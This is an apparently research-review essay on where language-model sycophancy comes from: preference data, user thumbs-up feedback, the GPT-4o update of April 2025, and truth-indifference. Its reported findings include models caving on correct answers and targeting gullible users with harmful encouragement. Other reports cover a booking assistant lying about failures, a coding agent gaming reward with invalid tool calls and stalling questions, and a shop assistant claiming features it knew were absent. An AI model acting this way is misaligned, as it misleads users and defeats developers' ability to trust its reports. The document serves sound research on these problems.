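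Three of the four increases during preference training were in OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic on every test. Its overall ELEPHANT score rose by only four points, but that figure averages out larger changes in how it replied to people whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. The share of replies that validated them rose from 74% to 88%, and the share that avoided direct guidance rose from 66% to 84%, while the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 88% to 71%.

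The largest increase in OLMo 3's agreement on opinion questions came even later, during reinforcement learning with answers checked by a program, when it rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. A model can evidently become more agreeable in a training stage that is not designed to reward agreement.

### What the training data suggest

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded each final model's internal activity as it gave answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's opinion. They used the average difference in activity between the two kinds of answer as a "sycophancy direction" and measured how strongly each training example activated it.

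SFT and preference examples had similar average scores in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, while preference examples scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3. But training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from SFT. Yang and colleagues infer that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy overall.

This evidence is weaker than the behavioural tests. One of the highest-scoring datasets consists of maths word problems about named people, and the solutions are not sycophantic. Strengthening the direction also made the models choose "Agree" more often on multiple-choice questions, even when "Disagree" matched the user's view. In written replies to 20 test prompts, strengthening it clearly increased sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but barely affected OLMo 3.

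Counting examples also doesn't show which stage had more influence, because SFT trains a model on single responses, whereas DPO trains it on the difference between two. In all three models' preference data, the preferred response scored higher on average than the rejected one. A small, consistent difference like this may affect behaviour more than the same number of SFT examples would.

### A model can change its answer less without being harder to influence

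Yao and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because the rate at which a model changes its answer reflects both how far a suggestion moves the model and how strongly the model favored its original answer beforehand.

They separated the two with multiple-choice questions, for which they could read the probability of each option directly. They showed each question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and calculated

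gap = ln P(model's original answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The gap measures how strongly the model prefers its own answer to the suggested one. The push measures how much the suggestion reduces that gap. A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and a wrong answer 25%, while a finished model gives them 95% and 1%. The log-odds in favour of the correct answer are 0.69 for the base model and 4.55 for the finished one. If a user suggests the wrong answer and this lowers the log-odds by 2 in both models, the base model now favours the wrong answer by almost 4 to 1, while the finished model still favours the correct one by about 13 to 1. The finished model looks more resistant, even though the suggestion shifted the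 log-odds equally in both.

Something like this happened in the real models. Training after the base stage made the typical lead of a model's preferred answer 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. The finished models therefore switched answers less often than their base versions when the prompt contained a suggestion, even though the suggestion influenced them no less. The larger leads also make the models harder for a user to correct when they are wrong.

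### Deference comes early, capitulation comes later

Every base model already moved towards claims in the prompt, and some sources moved it further than others. A professor, for example, generally had more influence than a stranger who was "almost always" wrong about such questions. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons in five pairs of base and finished models on four datasets. The same source had more influence on both models in the pair in 196 of 200 cases.

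This early deference has little to do with flattery. Giving more weight to a professor is sensible, and models probably learn to do so from internet text. Much of the effect comes from merely mentioning an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, though it makes no claim about the answer. The unreliable stranger's endorsement affected base models about as much as a bare mention.

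Models followed a different pattern when challenged in conversation. After a model had answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They divided the questions into fifths by how firmly each model held its answer. The three base models they could test changed no more than 20% of their answers in any fifth, except for Qwen2.5 in its two least firm fifths. The finished models changed more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

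Naming an alternative answer had a much stronger effect. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, models trained beyond the base stage answered X on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. That rose to 61% to 100% when the sentence came as a reply to their answer. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage after the base model. The finished version of Qwen2.5 changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so training an assistant doesn't inevitably produce this behavior.

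A base model may keep its answer because it has had too little practice at dialogue to treat an objection as something to act on. A study cited by Yao and colleagues also contradicts this part of the finding. In that study, base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers when challenged without a reason. The safest conclusion is that later training makes models of this size more likely to change a correct answer when a user objects.

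The study's results do not single out preference training as the cause. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest at the SFT checkpoint and DPO reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage. The other three model families had only base and finished versions available, so their results cannot separate the effects of the training stages.

### Preference pairs that look neutral can still teach capitulation

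Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Try again", without naming another answer. The SFT checkpoint changed its answer 12% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 32%.

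The preference data contained almost nothing like this situation. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The model did not give in to a false objection in any of them. An AI judge found that 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed the user's position. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

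The explanation seems to be how the developers made the pairs. In almost half of them, the preferred response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one came from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. The developers assumed the larger model would usually write the better response. Under bare objections, Qwen3-32B changed its answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%.

If one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

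r(response) = ln [P(response from preferred model) / P(response from rejected model)]

Training on this reward moves the student towards whatever distinguishes the preferred model from the rejected one. That can include habits that never appear openly in the training examples.

Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger teachers were usually both more capable and more sycophantic, which makes the effects of capability and sycophancy hard to separate. The OLMo 2 teachers were a small exception, because the 7-billion-parameter model capitulated more than the 32-billion one. The student followed the more sycophantic teacher rather than the larger one, capitulating 17.9% of the time when the smaller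 model's responses were labeled as preferred and 11.9% when the labels were reversed.

When DPO used the original Qwen pairs with Qwen3-32B preferred, the student went from capitulating 12% of the time to more than a third of the time. When the labels were reversed so that Qwen3-0.6B was preferred, the rate fell to 0.6% instead. The prompts and responses were the same, so the labels caused the difference.

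The model that gave in to only 0.6% of bare objections does not reliably defend the truth. Its accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to give a readable answer. When an objection named a specific wrong option, it gave in 82% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B shows the same contrast, with rates of 0.6% and 59%. A weak model may keep its answer under a bare objection because it tends to repeat itself or cannot find an alternative. DPO may therefore have taught OLMo 3 to act on corrections in general, which is useful when the user is right.

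Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour, with little effect. SFT on the preferred responses raised capitulation to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that compare preferred and rejected responses raised it at least as much as DPO. The comparison between responses seems to matter more than anything in the preferred responses alone.

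The clearest check comes from Tülu 3, whose original DPO stage lowered capitulation from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint with the same prompts, but used the two Qwen models to generate the responses. This time capitulation rose to 27%. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce this behaviour in the same model, depending on where the responses came from and how the developers labelled them.

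### Why the studies disagree about OLMo 3

Yang and colleagues report that OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint was 95% as sycophantic on SycEval as the preference-trained model. The same calculation on Blank and colleagues' main results gives 40%. The table compares the two studies.

| Model | Source of preference pairs | Yang and colleagues: wrong answer named, SFT to preference training | Blank and colleagues: bare objection, SFT to DPO |
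|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | About half by model size, most of the rest by GPT-4.1 | 60.5% to 63.8% | 12.5% to 31.6% |
| Tülu 3 | GPT judge | 50.9% to 45.1% | 11.4% to 7.0% |
| SmolLM3 | Tülu 3's pairs, plus a set of Qwen3 responses | 53.4% to 48.0% | Not tested |

Unlike SycEval's rebuttals, which all name a wrong answer, the objections in Blank and colleagues' main test never name one. They also ran a version with objections that did, such as "No, the answer is B. Correct yourself immediately." OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, which left preference training little room to increase the rate, and 96.7% after DPO. The SFT checkpoint's rate was therefore 101% of the DPO checkpoint's, even though this version used the same models and questions as the test that gave 40%.

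This explains much of the disagreement, but SycEval was not at its ceiling, and its score combines opposite trends. During preference training, OLMo 3's rate rose from 46.9% to 53.5% on maths questions but fell from 86.7% to 82.2% on medical ones. Half the rebuttals came before the question rather than after the model's answer, so the score also mixes deference with capitulation, which Yao and colleagues found to have different origins.

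How firmly models hold their answers can also make results differ. Preference training may make a model both more willing to yield and more confident in its first answer. Whether the model changes more or fewer answers depends on which effect is larger for the questions in the test. Yang and colleagues did not control for firmness. Blank and colleagues gave every model the same easy questions, but this does not control for how firmly each model holds its answers.

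All three studies found that Tülu 3's capitulation fell during DPO. But at the same stage, the model became more likely to side with the user's opinions, from 84.8% to 92.0%. Whether preference training made it more sycophantic therefore depends on which behavior is measured.

### Human ratings were mostly missing

None of the preference data in the table came directly from human raters. For OLMo 3, developers either assumed that the larger model's response was better or used GPT-4.1 to choose the winning and losing models. Tülu 3 used a GPT judge. SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's preference pairs and added a set whose name indicates that it contains responses from the same two Qwen models. These experiments therefore test how preference training changes a model, but they do not show what the model would have learned from human raters.

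Human preferences may still have reached the models indirectly. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, leading commercial models wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data, and those models had already been through preference training. If human raters rewarded flattery in an earlier model, and that model then wrote examples for Tülu 3, the flattery would show up at the SFT stage. Earlier stages were also exposed to this influence, because the data OLMo 3 saw between pretraining and SFT included Tülu 3's SFT examples as plain text, along with reasoning written by Google's Gemini.

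A behaviour can therefore appear at one stage of training but originate elsewhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers' choices of training data may matter more than human preferences. Their results support the advice to clean up SFT data, since much of the behaviour enters these models there, but do not rule out that human raters are responsible for the flattery in that data.

In a preliminary check of human preferences, Yang and colleagues used their sycophancy direction to score 1,000 pairs of replies to Reddit posts. The reply Reddit users preferred scored higher only about 52% of the time. But Reddit votes come mainly from bystanders, who have less reason than the original poster to reward a flattering reply. The direction also measures sycophancy imperfectly, as the example of the farmer's cows suggests.

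The preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed are still the more direct evidence about human judgement. They show that raters sometimes reward agreement and that preference models learn from them to do the same. It is less certain how much of a finished assistant's sycophancy comes from this.

### Few tests involve the people being flattered

Batzner and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Calling a response sycophantic implies that it seeks someone's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived it that way. Only one study used human evaluators, who rated the model's general performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for tests that don't involve people. The three studies from 2026 didn't measure people's perceptions either, since they rely on AI judges, answer probabilities or multiple-choice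 letters.

The objection is weak when a model gives in to a user on a factual question, because abandoning a correct answer is a mistake whether or not the user notices. A user who does not notice is more likely to rate the response highly, so asking people whether they feel flattered would miss some of the most harmful cases.

It matters much more for opinions and personal advice. The human-written replies supplied with ELEPHANT validated the user 19% of the time on open-ended questions, compared with 61% to 89% for the three finished models. Some of that difference is probably flattery, but some may be ordinary tact, and strangers replying online may be harsher than most people want an assistant to be. Researchers could begin to separate flattery from tact by asking users how a response came across, then asking again after they had heard the other side of the dispute or seen how the advice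 turned out.

### Isolating the effect of human raters

An experiment to measure how much human raters contribute to flattery should change only who supplies the labels. Researchers could start with a base model trained mostly on text from before chat assistants became common, then fine-tune it on answers written by people. The fine-tuned model would write both responses in every pair, which would remove the difference between teachers that Blank and colleagues found. Many prompts should include a belief or piece of work the user cares about.

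Several groups would then label the same pairs:

- the people who wrote the prompts;
- paid annotators who had no stake in the conversation;
- specialists with enough time and information to check the answers;
- an AI judge.

The researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each set of labels, with the same method and optimisation pressure, and another on random labels as a control. If the prompt writers' labels produced more sycophancy than the specialists', the difference would estimate the effect of human error. A difference between prompt writers and paid annotators would show how much of the sycophancy comes from people rating replies to their own opinions. The researchers should test each model with bare objections, named alternatives, opinion questions and requests for praise, and measure gap and push separately.

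A second arm could test the indirect route by repeating the experiment with SFT answers written by an existing commercial assistant. If the model became sycophantic before anyone labelled any pairs, the assistant's answers would be the immediate source. To trace the behaviour further back, the assistant's maker would have to run the same comparison on the assistant's own training data.

Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to reproduce OLMo 3's rise in capitulation. At one to ten dollars a label, each human group would cost between $75,000 and $750,000, which is substantial but not prohibitive, and specialists would probably cost more. Researchers could spend less by taking an existing set of human preferences, having an AI judge and a small group of specialists relabel the pairs in which agreement conflicts with accuracy, and training on each version of the set.

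## What do models learn when the users themselves do the rating?

Thumbs up, emojis and other reactions from users cost developers almost nothing to collect, but they differ from paid annotators' ratings in ways that affect what a model learns. Users have a personal stake in the answer, so someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly has a reason to reward a "no". Developers can instruct annotators to mark down flattery, but each user decides what a thumbs up means. Users also tend to react before they have acted on the advice and seen how it turned out. Finally, the conversation contains clues about the user who will rate the reply, whereas the model usually has no information about an annotator.

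*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of human preferences. Chatbot Arena's votes come from real users. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, crowdworkers chose replies as if they had written the requests themselves. Community Alignment collected choices from annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored how much each reply agreed with the user. The table shows how often the preferred reply agreed more with the user than the other reply did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

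| Claims made by the user | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, users rewarded agreement slightly less than crowdworkers did, and much of that agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The large difference was on invalid claims about morals or relationships. The margin was also larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5). The groups rated different replies to different prompts, so the contrast may not be entirely due to who did the rating. Still, it suggests that user votes are least reliable on the personal questions where people most want support.

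### When only a few users are easy to sway

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from users who reward harmful replies. Language models played the users, because repeatedly deploying such a model to real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult. There were four settings:

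- Therapy: the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewards encouragement.
- Booking: a tool that the user cannot see fails to book a ticket, and the user dislikes hearing about the error.
- Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives later replies higher ratings after trying it and having a good experience.
- Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion, and the user rewards agreement.

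The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and each conversation lasted one or two exchanges. The same Llama model supplied the users' ratings in three settings, and GPT-4o-mini supplied them in the advice setting. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those with especially high or low ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which suits thumbs up and down because it learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than from pairs.

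When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, said failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible, because it is unrealistic to assume that everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to take drugs. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' notes implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and continued to give the others appropriate advice. The model also learned to treat the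 two groups differently when their backgrounds differed in ways other than gullibility.

The reweighting formula applies separately to each prompt, which includes whatever the conversation reveals about the user, so the majority's ratings do little to protect susceptible users whom the model can identify. Suppose a model initially gives harmful encouragement in 1% of replies. Susceptible users, who make up 2% of users, rate these replies 2 points above sound advice, and everyone else rates them 2 points below. If the model cannot tell users apart, the average gap is −1.92 points, and training almost eliminates the encouragement.

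If the conversation reveals which users are susceptible, training at β = 3 multiplies the odds of harmful encouragement by e⁶, or about 400, for those users and divides them by 400 for everyone else. Susceptible users then receive harmful encouragement about 80% of the time. Across all users, the rate rises only from 1% to 1.6%, which a developer could easily miss. The best-scoring policy encourages susceptible users at the same rate regardless of the group's size, although a very small group might provide too few examples for real training to find that policy.

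Standard tests also missed the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as before training. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings but not others, and sometimes made the problem harder to see. With filtering, for example, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged the user from travelling.

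These experiments show that a model can learn to target users who reward harmful replies when the conversation reveals who they are. They don't measure how many real users would reward such replies, because the researchers wrote that tendency into the simulation. Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice setting unrealistic. Later studies have trained models on real users' reactions, but none appears to have tested whether the models learn to target susceptible users.

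### Training on real reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot on heart emojis from users, who gave them to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers fitted a reward model to a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested the chatbot on the public by randomly assigning users to one of three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

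| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Real users gave the trained model more hearts, so the reward model was scoring highly at least some things that users like. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The absolute increase was small, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Because few users react at all, training followed the tastes of those who do.

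The aggressive version also learned to end conversations for no reason. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye each time. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart in the training data, because people often leave one as they finish a chat. The reward model learned this association, and training then taught the model to say goodbye, even though the users had not misjudged anything. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

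Han and colleagues did not measure whether the replies became less accurate or more sycophantic. The helpfulness score came from a reward model fitted to annotators' choices, so its decline shows a conflict between what annotators and users reward, but not which group was right. The study shows that training on user reactions can change a model's manner and create a visible exploit. It does not show that such training misleads people.

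A second team at Meta decided against using such reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model that predicted these reactions gave a higher score to long answers than to useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. The share of positive reactions varied so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognising the activity instead of judging the reply.

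Meta's main reward for these characters came from trained annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. Meta also predicted whether users would give a thumbs up or keep chatting, but used those predictions only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Annotators' choices did not prevent overoptimisation either. In version 12, a reward model for user conversations scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a seven-day test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. Gao and colleagues measured quality with another reward model, whereas here the decline appeared in the behaviour of real people. Engagement is still a poor measure of quality, since a flattering companion may hold people's attention well.

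User behaviour may be a better guide in coding, where people soon find out whether the work is any good. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the autocomplete model made by Cursor, a code editor company, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version of its coding agent as often as every five hours. In one test, training on user responses raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

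The coding agent Composer also learned two exploits. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make one on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a low score. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The first exploit came from a fault in the data pipeline, unrelated to users' judgement, and the second came from Cursor's formula for turning user behaviour into reward. Cursor corrected both.

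Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder, because people who need working code are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This is plausible for code that fails quickly, but less so for code with a hidden security flaw or for marriage advice, where the user may rate the answer long before learning that it was bad.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming too flattering involved GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025, after which the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,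 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

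Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and none of the company's release checks tested for it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

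The live test was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. OpenAI's live tests track thumbs up and down, choices between two replies, and how much people use the model. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would probably pass. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on whether users liked the replies, and OpenAI gave their doubts less weight.

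In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, invite some users to try new versions early and announce even small updates.

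The episode shows that users can approve of a model in a live test even though its developer withdraws it days later for being sycophantic. We can't conclude that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy, because the update made several changes at once and neither account compares it with a version without the new reward. The two accounts also differ on how new the signal was. The first describes thumbs up and down as a normal part of shaping the model, while the second calls them an additional reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had added such a reward and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

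Memory is another possible cause. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In later tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, without further training. Giving the models a conversation with a different person also raised it, so matching a particular user's views is not the only cause.

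OpenAI had also set out to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive, and this change is another possible cause. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that tuning models for warmth raised errors by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. Training for a friendlier tone could therefore produce some of this behaviour even without a reward based on thumbs up.

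### How flattering answers affect the people who rate them

OpenAI's accounts do not measure how the flattery affected users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on posts where a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

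In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from such posts. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives and exchanged eight rounds of messages with a sycophantic or a critical model.

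The table shows how sycophantic replies changed participants' answers compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
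| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them more certain of themselves and less willing to make amends. Neither a warm tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI significantly changed either effect. In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair.

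The quality ratings in the live chat suggest how strong this bias might be in training. If the two groups were equal in size and ratings were roughly normal, the reported margin of error implies that a random sycophantic conversation would be rated higher than a random critical one about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60 to 40 preference in the earlier example, which raised agreement from 30% to 76% at β = 5. The estimate is rough, since each participant rated only one conversation, and real training also rewards other qualities.

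The evidence that sycophancy misled people is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where participants were defending behaviour that the forum had condemned. Nobody had judged who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right to feel more confident. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The differences may therefore come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves. The study measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they made up with the other person or came back to the chatbot.

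Cheng and colleagues' results show that users can reward a reply that distorts their judgement. A model trained on such ratings could learn to exploit this, but the study did not train one. Han and colleagues show that training on users' reactions can change a deployed model, but they did not test users' judgement. No published study appears to have done both with the same users and model.

### User ratings and flattery in current assistants

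Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the model. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

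In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems received a thumbs up more often than average. Some users later regretted what they had done, such as sending messages that Claude had written for them. A rating given during the conversation would not capture that regret, which is a reason to collect feedback after people know the consequences.

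Users may have given the higher ratings for reasons other than the harmful part of the reply. Risky conversations were more common on personal subjects such as relationships, where people may give more thumbs up whatever the model writes. The users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so replacing users' ratings with a model's scores would not necessarily solve the problem.

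Anthropic has also measured sycophancy when people ask Claude for personal guidance. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure and gave praise in proportion to merit.

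Anthropic then added training data on relationship guidance for its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic measured this with its own classifier, and the results do not show how much of the original sycophancy came from user ratings, earlier training or the other models whose writing Claude had learned from. However, they show that a developer can substantially reduce sycophancy in a deployed assistant without waiting for users to stop rewarding it.

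## Do these exploits grow into deliberate deception?

A model can flatter a user or pad an answer without saying anything it represents as false, so evidence that it exploits raters does not show that it deliberately deceives them. Whether exploits grow into deliberate deception depends on whether the model says things it represents as false and whether learning one exploit leads it to others that training never rewarded. Either could happen without the other. A shopping assistant might lie about televisions but be honest about everything else, and a model that had learned to cheat on many kinds of task might do so openly.

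### Indifference to truth and lying

In the 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth in order to contradict it, from bullshitters, who want to influence an audience and don't care whether what they say is true. *Machine Bullshit*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, tests whether RLHF makes language models indifferent to truth in this sense.

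Their main experiment simulated an online shop. The user sees the prices of three products and asks for one with a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant also sees a list of each product's features. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether the list marked the requested feature as present, marked it as absent or omitted it, which produced 3,600 scenarios. They chose the cheapest product because finding the feature at the lowest price would please the user most, so admitting that it was missing would reduce satisfaction the most.

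The researchers compared two open models from Meta with versions they had trained for immediate user satisfaction in an earlier study. A language model then classified what each reply claimed. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the list showed | Llama-2-7b, before RLHF | Llama-2-7b, after | Llama-3-8b, before RLHF | Llama-3-8b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
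| Feature present | 76.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 22.3% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 18.8% | 70.9% | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, both models usually told the customer what the customer hoped to hear. The facts still had some effect on their claims, since Llama-3-8b claimed the feature about 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't. But the association between fact and claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

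A false claim could also come from confusion, so Liang and colleagues compared the models' claims with their beliefs. They asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim across many statements, with a claim scored 1 if the model affirms the statement and 0 if it denies it. If claims follow beliefs closely, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. If the two are uncorrelated, the index is 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained models made more claims at every level of belief, with the largest increase where belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models became less committed to reporting the facts rather than confused about them.

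### What the index can show

A model that always asserted the opposite of its belief would have an r of −1 and an index of 0, the same index as an honest model. The sign of r distinguishes the two. But most dishonest speakers lie less consistently, and the index can make their lies look like indifference to the truth.

Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a 90% chance of being true and the other half a 10% chance. It affirms all the likely statements and 80% of the unlikely ones. The correlation is then 0.33 and the index 0.67, which suggests considerable indifference. Yet 40% of the model's answers affirm statements it considers only 10% likely to be true, so a pattern of indifference across all the answers can include many individual answers that the model represents as probably false.

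The index also cannot show why claims stop depending on beliefs. A salesperson who says yes whatever the facts are would have a high index, whether they were lying to make the sale or had never looked up the facts. Researchers could separate the two cases by changing the consequences of a false claim. If the customer were about to read the feature list, a lying salesperson would have a reason to stop, while a careless one would carry on as before. Liang and colleagues did not run such a test.

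The measure of belief also has limits. It relies on the probability the model assigns to a multiple-choice answer, which RLHF can also change. The question is asked in a separate exchange, so a model might choose "no" when asked directly but not use that information while writing a sales reply. The results for absent features are harder to attribute to these limits, because the prompt listed the feature as absent and the untrained Llama-3-8b falsely claimed it was present only 11.8% of the time. The trained model probably still had access to the fact it contradicted.

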